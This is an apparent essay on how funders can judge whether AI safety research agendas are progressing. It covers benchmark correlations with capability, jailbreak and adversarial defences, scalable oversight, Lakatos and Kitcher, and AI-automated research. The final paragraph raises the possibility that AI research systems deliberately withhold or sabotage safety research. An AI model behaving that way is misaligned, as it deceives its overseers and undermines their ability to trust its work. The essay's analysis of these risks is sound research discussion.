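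How closely calibration appears to track accuracy depends heavily on how calibration is measured. A model is well calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but for a yes-or-no outcome the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has a worse score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

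These correlations describe benchmarks rather than methods. The best way to judge a method is to test the same model with and without it, as Sharma and colleagues did with Anthropic's classifiers. If that is impossible, an outsider can use other models' scores to fit a line that predicts safety from capability. Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a safety test and its old one scored 70, but the line predicts 78 for a model as capable as the new one. The company's safety work could then explain only two of the ten points.

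This distinction weakens one of Ren and colleagues' conclusions. They argue from the correlations for GPQA and QuALITY that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capability work. But the debate experiments led by Parrish, Michael and Khan used stories from QuALITY to measure how much a procedure helped judges, not how well a model answered alone. The correlation therefore doesn't count against the results of those experiments, though it would count against a company's claim that a higher GPQA score showed better oversight.

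Adjusting for capability can also reveal progress that a raw safety score hides. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design weapons. If developers keep a model's dangerous knowledge constant while the rest of the model improves, they have made progress even though its safety score hasn't changed.

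### How well the correlations hold up

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post in which Ren's team summarised the paper, raised a problem. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so a benchmark's correlation with capability may reflect how the field developed rather than the benchmark itself. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to include. A member of the team agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and called them a practical starting point. In the post, the team also says that TruthfulQA was less correlated with capability among weaker models and predicts a similar change for sycophancy.

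Wang and colleagues later showed how large this problem can be. On R-Judge, they measured how often each model correctly labelled harmless records as harmless. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, among their first nine models, but 0.16 among twenty. When they scored both harmless and unsafe records, the correlation for the same twenty models was 0.71. Ren and colleagues used more models, but a figure based on 26 is still rather uncertain.

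Other results partly support the original finding. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks on the same subject, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report, was more closely related to measures of reasoning than to other measures of bias. In one BBQ question, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but the model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

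Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that tests of what models know track capability more closely than tests of how they tend to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests behaviour, fits this pattern, with a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained about 10% of the variation in jailbreak robustness, which is also a low correlation, at roughly 0.3.

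### Would the signs have worked?

By early 2018, a funder with this list would have had good reason to doubt most defences against adversarial examples. Outsiders had evaded all ten detectors they tested and weakened seven of the nine defences from ICLR 2018. Thermometer encoding had done worse than the simple baseline of adversarial training alone.

Repeated errors would not have stood out yet, because Carlini could still draw a new lesson from each group of failures up to ICLR 2018. They would have stood out by 2020, after he and three colleagues broke thirteen more defences in two months with familiar techniques. Scope would have looked fine throughout, because the threat model hardly changed.

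Adversarial training would have passed most of these checks in 2018, so the funder would have needed to apply them to each hard core separately. If the funder had judged the field as a whole, it would have rejected the one approach that later improved.

This list omits the most obvious sign, an improving best result, because it would have misled people in 2020. Carlini recalls in *Some Lessons* that the best robust accuracy seemed to be rising in roughly a straight line, which made him fairly optimistic. If that trend had continued, accuracy would have been about 90% by the time of his talk, but it had levelled off.

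A useful list of signs also has to avoid classifying a field as degenerating when it is about to succeed. In his 2019 talk on measuring progress, Carlini compared adversarial robustness with image generation. Generated images improved enormously between 2014 and 2017, while work on adversarial examples made much less progress between 2013 and 2019, a period twice as long. In 2022, Carlini extended the comparison with a picture of a corgi riding a bike through Times Square, which a program had generated from a written description.

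The list would probably have raised a false alarm about image generation in 2014. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini quotes two unnamed critics from that time. One called the theory "primitive" and the experiments "pretty basic", and the other wanted evidence that the method helped with real tasks. A funder who checked for gains over a baseline in 2014 might well have agreed. By 2017 the pictures would have shown that the field was progressing, though the sign based on the effort needed to break a method would still not have applied. These signs therefore work only when there are several versions of a method to compare, and are a poor guide to a field's first paper.

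Image generation is also an easier problem, because a generator succeeds if most of its pictures look good, while a defence has to withstand the worst attack. Encryption is a fairer comparison because it has attackers too. Carlini noted that cryptographers took less than six years to produce AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect". AES would have shown signs of progress early on. The American standards agency published its requirements before teams submitted their designs in 1998, and rival experts then spent about two years trying to break the candidates. The winning design had fixed requirements and a stable threat model, and it was hard to break.

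### Reading the four fields

The table applies the list to the four fields described earlier. "Unknown" means that none of the studies described so far measured the quantity.

| Sign | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreak defence | Layered safeguards | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest gap | 3 points for adversarial training, 13 to over 50 for six add-ons | Very large: attack success rose from near 0% to above 90% for most of twelve defences | Unknown for whole systems | Small for debate on stories; newer results are mixed |
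| Cost to break | Low for add-ons, often a few days | Mostly unknown | Rising: from 10 minutes to over 7 hours in one comparison | Unknown |
| Tests fixed in advance | Yes, since 2020 | Seldom, apart from lists of old attacks | Partly, but companies set many of the tests | Partly; researchers changed the set-up after null results |
| Scope | Narrow and stable | Wide, but often unstated | Narrow and stated in advance | Narrower after some tests |
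| Forecasts | Two modest successes | Claims about unseen attacks failed in four families | One success, not by a wide margin | One clear success and one clear failure |
| Gain over a baseline | Large for adversarial training, little or none for most add-ons | Mixed | Large: 95% of automated attacks blocked, against 14% for the model alone | Large over one adviser, 0.3 to 3.7 points over hearing two |
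| Gain beyond capability | Yes | Mostly unknown | Yes for Anthropic's classifiers | Yes, where the judge stayed the same |
| Price in usefulness | About 8 to 12 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | About 1 to 50 points of tasks completed | About 0.05% of real traffic refused | Unknown |
| Repeated errors | Yes, for add-ons | Yes | Unknown | Some: judges still favour long arguments |

Adding up the good and bad entries in a column would be a mistake, because several signs can have the same cause. Weak testing produces both large retest gaps and repeated errors, so the bad entries for jailbreak defence are not independent evidence. Layered safeguards look best, but the companies that sell them supplied many of the figures. For scalable oversight, the most important missing measurement is how much effort a skilled debater would need to fool a judge reliably, and this gap matters more as models improve.

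### When researchers are paid for good signs

All nine signs would become less reliable if grants depended on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Ren and colleagues think this pressure already affects what people call safety research. Researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and companies do so to look responsible. People also tend to label work by well-known safety researchers as safety research by default.

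Each sign is easy to game. A group can shrink its retest gap by claiming less or by finding a lenient retester. It can make its design harder to break by keeping it secret, or forecast things that nobody doubts. It can also choose which models to include until it finds a correlation it likes. Wang and colleagues had scores for 18 models on two safety measures, and the correlation between the measures was close to zero. When they drew seven of the models at random, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, a quarter of the time. Someone who draws four such groups has about a 68% chance of finding at least one strong correlation to report.

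Asking researchers to use benchmarks properly hasn't worked very well. Ren and colleagues point out that BBQ's designers included its unambiguous questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported accuracy on them as a safety result. In research on blurred and noisy images, early measures adjusted for a model's general ability, but later researchers stopped using them. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks whose scores don't easily rise with capability. A funder could also make a grant conditional on testing the same model with and without the method.

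Some signs are harder to manipulate when judged together, such as scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Similarly, a group that claims less to shrink its retest gap will have to explain its narrower scope. Funders can also pay outsiders for each defence they break, as long as the designers do not choose the outsiders.

If a funder treats unknown entries as neutral, a group with bad results does best by publishing nothing. A missing figure should count against a group that could have measured it, such as a company that never reports how many harmless requests its filters block, but not if nobody can run the test yet. Sometimes outsiders can supply the figure, as FAR.AI did for four commercial models.

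## How long should a stalled agenda be given?

Even when an agenda fails most of these checks, a funder may not know whether to stop funding it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and MIRI scaled back agendas on their own judgement, but few groups do. A group that wants three more years can always point to a programme that recovered after most people had given up on it.

### Why not wait a little longer?

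Paul Feyerabend objected to Lakatos's whole approach in an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which Lakatos and Musgrave edited. Lakatos had argued that scientists should not reject a young theory at its first failed test, because it may improve. Feyerabend pointed out that a declining programme may improve too. He wrote that Lakatos's standards "have practical force only if they are combined with a time limit", but that whatever the limit, one can ask why researchers shouldn't wait a little longer. Without a limit, researchers can continue a programme however long it has been degenerating, but a limit may lead them to abandon one that was about to recover. In a passage from his later book *Against Method*, which the blog post *Feyerabend 16* (2018) reproduces, he compared such a programme to a caterpillar just before it becomes a butterfly.

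Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. He argued that there is no "instant rationality", so researchers may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they don't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. But he thought this freedom was more limited than it seems, because journal editors should refuse papers that only repeat the old position or explain failures away, and research foundations should refuse to fund such work. He admitted that these decisions would take common sense and said researchers should be able to appeal against them.

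The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing. It compares a standard that gives no guidance on what to do to a police force that can call people criminals but can't arrest them. If foundations withdraw funding, the standard has consequences, but it may also end a programme that would have recovered. Lakatos saw successive drafts of Feyerabend's argument over six years, but his surviving letters contain jokes about taking Feyerabend to pieces and no counterargument.

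Feyerabend is right that nobody can name a number of years that suits every programme. His question is easier for a funder to answer, though, because waiting costs money that could support something else. Years without results are also evidence. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound agenda has a 30% chance each year of producing a confirmed novel prediction, and that an unsound one never produces any. The chance that the agenda is sound falls to 26% after three years without such a prediction, 14% after five, and 3% after ten. Each of these years weakens the case for another grant without settling it, so the funder can reduce support gradually.

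How long to wait depends heavily on how often a sound agenda should succeed. If the yearly chance is 5% instead of 30%, ten years without a result still leave a 37% chance that the agenda is sound. In a stagnant programme, where nobody can yet run the decisive test, the yearly chance is close to zero, so a lack of results is almost no evidence about whether the agenda is sound. This is why Branahl recommends patience until the outside obstacle is gone. A group that asks for patience should therefore say in advance how soon it expects results. If it waits until results have failed to appear, it can choose an estimate that excuses any delay.

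### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks are the hardest case for anyone who wants to drop a research agenda because of its bad record. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that networks of this kind could not compute some quite simple functions.

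The best-known example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A perceptron's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold t. With no inputs on, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be negative. With one input on, the unit must switch on, so each weight must be greater than t. But then the two weights together also exceed t, so no choice of weights can stop the unit from wrongly switching on when both inputs are on.

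A second layer of units solves the problem easily. One unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on if both are, and a third switches on only if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could compute more, but nobody had a good way to train them. They judged intuitively that extending their study to such networks would be "sterile", and they called for research to check this.

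Most AI researchers and funders turned to other methods, some of them before *Perceptrons* appeared. A minority continued working on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Interest first revived in 1986, 17 years after the book, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers, which Paul Werbos had described in his 1974 thesis. Networks fell out of favour again around 2000 and returned for good after the 2012 ImageNet contest, 43 years after the book.

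By Lakatos's criteria, a funder in 1975 would have been justified in calling neural network research a degenerating programme, because its boldest forecasts had failed and it had few recent successes. That assessment was accurate, but it was a very poor guide to what neural networks would later do. The case therefore supports Feyerabend on one important point, that a bad record should not lead everyone to stop.

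The history of neural networks gives much less support to the idea that every stalled agenda deserves decades of full funding. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, and researchers revived the programme by training networks with more layers. Continuing it was also cheap, because a few professors could work on it with the computers they had. And people remember this case because it ended well. Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had abandoned it, and it never came back.

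A funder in 1975 could have asked what the neural network programme lacked and whether anybody was working on it. It most obviously lacked a method for training networks with several layers, and the funder could have paid a few people to look for one. Computing power and large datasets turned out to be just as important, but the researchers couldn't control those. The programme still would not have counted as stagnant in Branahl's sense, because a rival approach was getting results on the same problems.

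### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

The rival was symbolic AI, whose hard core was the claim that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to symbols that represent facts. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange a simulated world of toy blocks. Researchers hoped to extend such programs from toy worlds to the real one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised the field since 1965, thought the researchers would fail because people rely on know-how that nobody can write down as rules.

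In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus used Lakatos's term to call symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. It had begun with impressive results in limited areas and then got stuck on common sense, and researchers had responded by adding more and more rules. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, spent decades entering everyday knowledge by hand without producing a machine with common sense.

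Dreyfus's verdict on symbolic AI has held up well. He was an outsider, and he gave it while the programme still had many supporters. Neural networks later overtook symbolic AI on the problems he thought it couldn't solve, such as understanding ordinary language. So people can sometimes apply Lakatos's criteria correctly to a programme that is still active.

But Dreyfus had been predicting failure for 27 years by then, and a critic who does that for long enough will often be right eventually. He also doubted that neural networks would learn to generalise as people do unless they closely resembled human brains. A funder who treated his verdict on symbolic AI as a verdict on machine intelligence would have missed neural networks, the approach that worked. The failure of the hard core also did not make every symbolic method useless. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov,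 mainly by using fast search and partly hand-written rules for scoring positions.

A funder who recognised that symbolic AI was in decline would not have known from that alone what to support instead. Someone who moved all their money to neural networks in 1992 would have chosen correctly and then waited twenty years for the decisive success.

### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it removes part of the difficulty. A funder in 1975 had no good reason to believe that neural networks would succeed, but may still have had good reason to pay someone to work on them. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, describe pursuit as developing an idea, drawing out its consequences and testing them, none of which requires believing it. Weak reasons, such as an analogy with something that worked elsewhere, can justify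 pursuing an idea even if they would not justify accepting it.

Duerr and Fischer treat pursuing an idea as an investment. A funder should weigh what it might learn, and how likely it is to learn it, against the cost, so a long shot can be worth two salaries but not a hundred. The safest investments are tests that will be informative whatever the result. Physicists could argue for the Large Hadron Collider on these grounds, because they would learn a lot from either finding the Higgs boson or ruling it out. In scalable oversight, the proposed debates about arguments with planted flaws come close, since they would show whether honest debaters can win even when nobody can find the flaw.

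*The Plausibility of Research Programs* (2022) argues that there can be objective reasons for pursuing a new programme, which it says Feyerabend, Kuhn and Lakatos doubted. Its example is Copernicus, whose theory was no better than Ptolemy's by the usual criteria but had features that gave early followers good reasons to develop it.

It seems odd for a researcher who wants to find the truth to spend her career on whichever of two theories she thinks is less likely to be true. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that this choice begins to look rational only when she considers what everyone else is doing.

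### How to divide researchers between two approaches

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. But if each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, nobody will find a structure that can only be found by guesswork. Someone in charge of all the chemists who wanted the answer would tell some of them to build models.

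To work out how many, Kitcher assumes that each extra researcher helps less than the one before. With n people working on a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. He also assumes that at most one of the methods can work. The best division comes when moving one more person either way would gain nothing. With N researchers in total, that means assigning

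n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

of them to the more promising method, where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' values of p.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and the chances of success with unlimited effort are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. The formula gives 10 + 0.693/0.2, or about 13.5.

| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 18 | 2 | 55.5% |
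| 13 | 7 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 56.9% |

Models are only half as promising, but about a third of the chemists should work on them. Models would deserve some effort as long as their chance of success with unlimited effort was above roughly 8%.

Kitcher also asks what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize, which goes with equal probability to anyone using the successful method. Some will then switch to models because fewer people are competing there. With these numbers, they settle with 2 on models and 18 on the other method, about halfway from the worst division in the table to the best. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that scientific and outside institutions also affect the division, so funders could help improve it.

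In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until enough researchers work on it. One person who switches to it achieves almost nothing, so a whole laboratory has to switch together. A funder who wants to sustain an unpopular agenda may therefore do better to fund one complete group than to give small grants to isolated researchers.

Nobody knows the values of p and k for a real agenda. Kitcher compares the idealisation that they are known to the ones philosophers make when they assign probabilities to theories. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised his model, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches without knowing in advance which will succeed. Kitcher's calculation is still a useful check on intuition, because it shows that an approach can deserve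 support even when nobody thinks it is the best one.

### Patience under a deadline

The neural network researchers could still succeed 43 years late, but safety researchers may not have that long because dangerous systems could arrive first. This concern was MIRI's main reason for scaling back its research.

In Kitcher's model, a deadline changes the best division of researchers. If progress depends on the total number of person-years, halving the time available halves k. The best division of the 20 chemists is then 17 on X-rays and 3 on the alternative, which beats putting everyone on X-rays by less than one percentage point. With a quarter of the time, all 20 should use X-rays. When there is little time, early work on the best approach is worth more than a start on the alternative.

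Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion for rival theories. A divided community takes longer to commit to one theory, so dividing it is less worthwhile when immediate action is more valuable. Suppose one theory has a 60% chance of being true and its rival 40%, and a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its current problems if enough people work on it. In his model, dividing the researchers is worthwhile only if a delayed answer is worth at least 40% as much as an immediate one.

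Kitcher's result assumes that the loss from backing a false theory equals the gain from backing the true one, which may not hold for AI safety. If everyone relies on one safety method and it fails in a powerful system, the loss could be far larger. If the loss were three times the gain, the community in this example should never put everyone on the likelier theory. But Kitcher also assumes that an unresolved dispute causes no loss. Companies may release a powerful system before researchers know which safety method works, in which case keeping both options open offers little protection. A deadline therefore favours concentrating on one method most strongly when companies will not wait for an answer.

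Funders can also set their limits too short. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a life sciences study in which long grants that tolerated early failure led to more novel work. Researchers who have to show results every year will probably choose problems they already know how to solve.

### When AI does some of the research

AI may shorten the wait for results from a stalled agenda by speeding up the research. If it doubled the speed of all of an agenda's research, a decade of work would take five years.

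But AI can speed up capability research too, which brings the deadline closer. Suppose an agenda needs ten more years at the old pace, six for experiments that a computer can check and four for deciding which questions and definitions make sense. Suppose also that dangerous systems are nine years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the speed of the experiments and of capability research but doesn't help with the rest, the agenda will take seven years and the systems will arrive in four and a half. The agenda will then finish two and a half years late, compared with one year late without AI.

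In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why automation may speed up research unevenly. He divides research by how people judge it. Attempts to raise a number, which are common in capability research, are the easiest to judge. What he calls normal science is harder, but people can still check a prediction, an experiment or a proof. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, is the hardest because people can only think about whether an argument is right. He puts much of alignment research in the middle group and is fairly optimistic about automating it.

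On this view, a stalled agenda deserves more patience if outsiders can check its results. Work on adversarial training or debate could speed up a lot, because researchers can check results by attacking a network or comparing a judge's verdict with a known answer. In agent foundations, a computer can check a theorem about how an ideal agent reasons, but not whether the theorem's definitions describe the systems people are worried about.

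Carlsmith thinks automated researchers could first improve the methods for checking research, including scalable oversight, and people could then use those methods on the harder questions, so the conceptual work doesn't have to wait for humans. He also warns that alignment is a young field with few good examples and few experts to give feedback. That is a reason to keep a small group working on a slow agenda now, since somebody will have to recognise good work when AI systems produce it.

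Asaria and colleagues organised about ten thousand AI researchers into competing laboratories, and their experience shows how checking can become the bottleneck. They asked the laboratories to improve the early training of language models, without suggesting a method. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power by building a large model from a smaller trained one. Several others tested the underlying claim without communicating, and they did not all agree. Although the question had a numerical answer, the laboratories needed another round of grants to settle it.

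Having many AI researchers doesn't guarantee the variety Kitcher wanted either. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. In their own system, the laboratories soon converged on the same approach. Asaria and colleagues try to prevent this by creating researchers with different attitudes to risk, including "mavericks" who avoid what others have tried. They also pay sceptics to replicate or refute results, and they record every researcher's reasons for declining to work on a problem, whereas few human fields record why people gave up on an idea.

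AI systems that do research could also make it harder to tell that an agenda has stalled. Carlsmith considers whether such systems might deliberately withhold good safety research or sabotage it. If a thousand of them made no progress on an agenda, a funder couldn't be sure whether the idea was bad or the systems weren't really trying.
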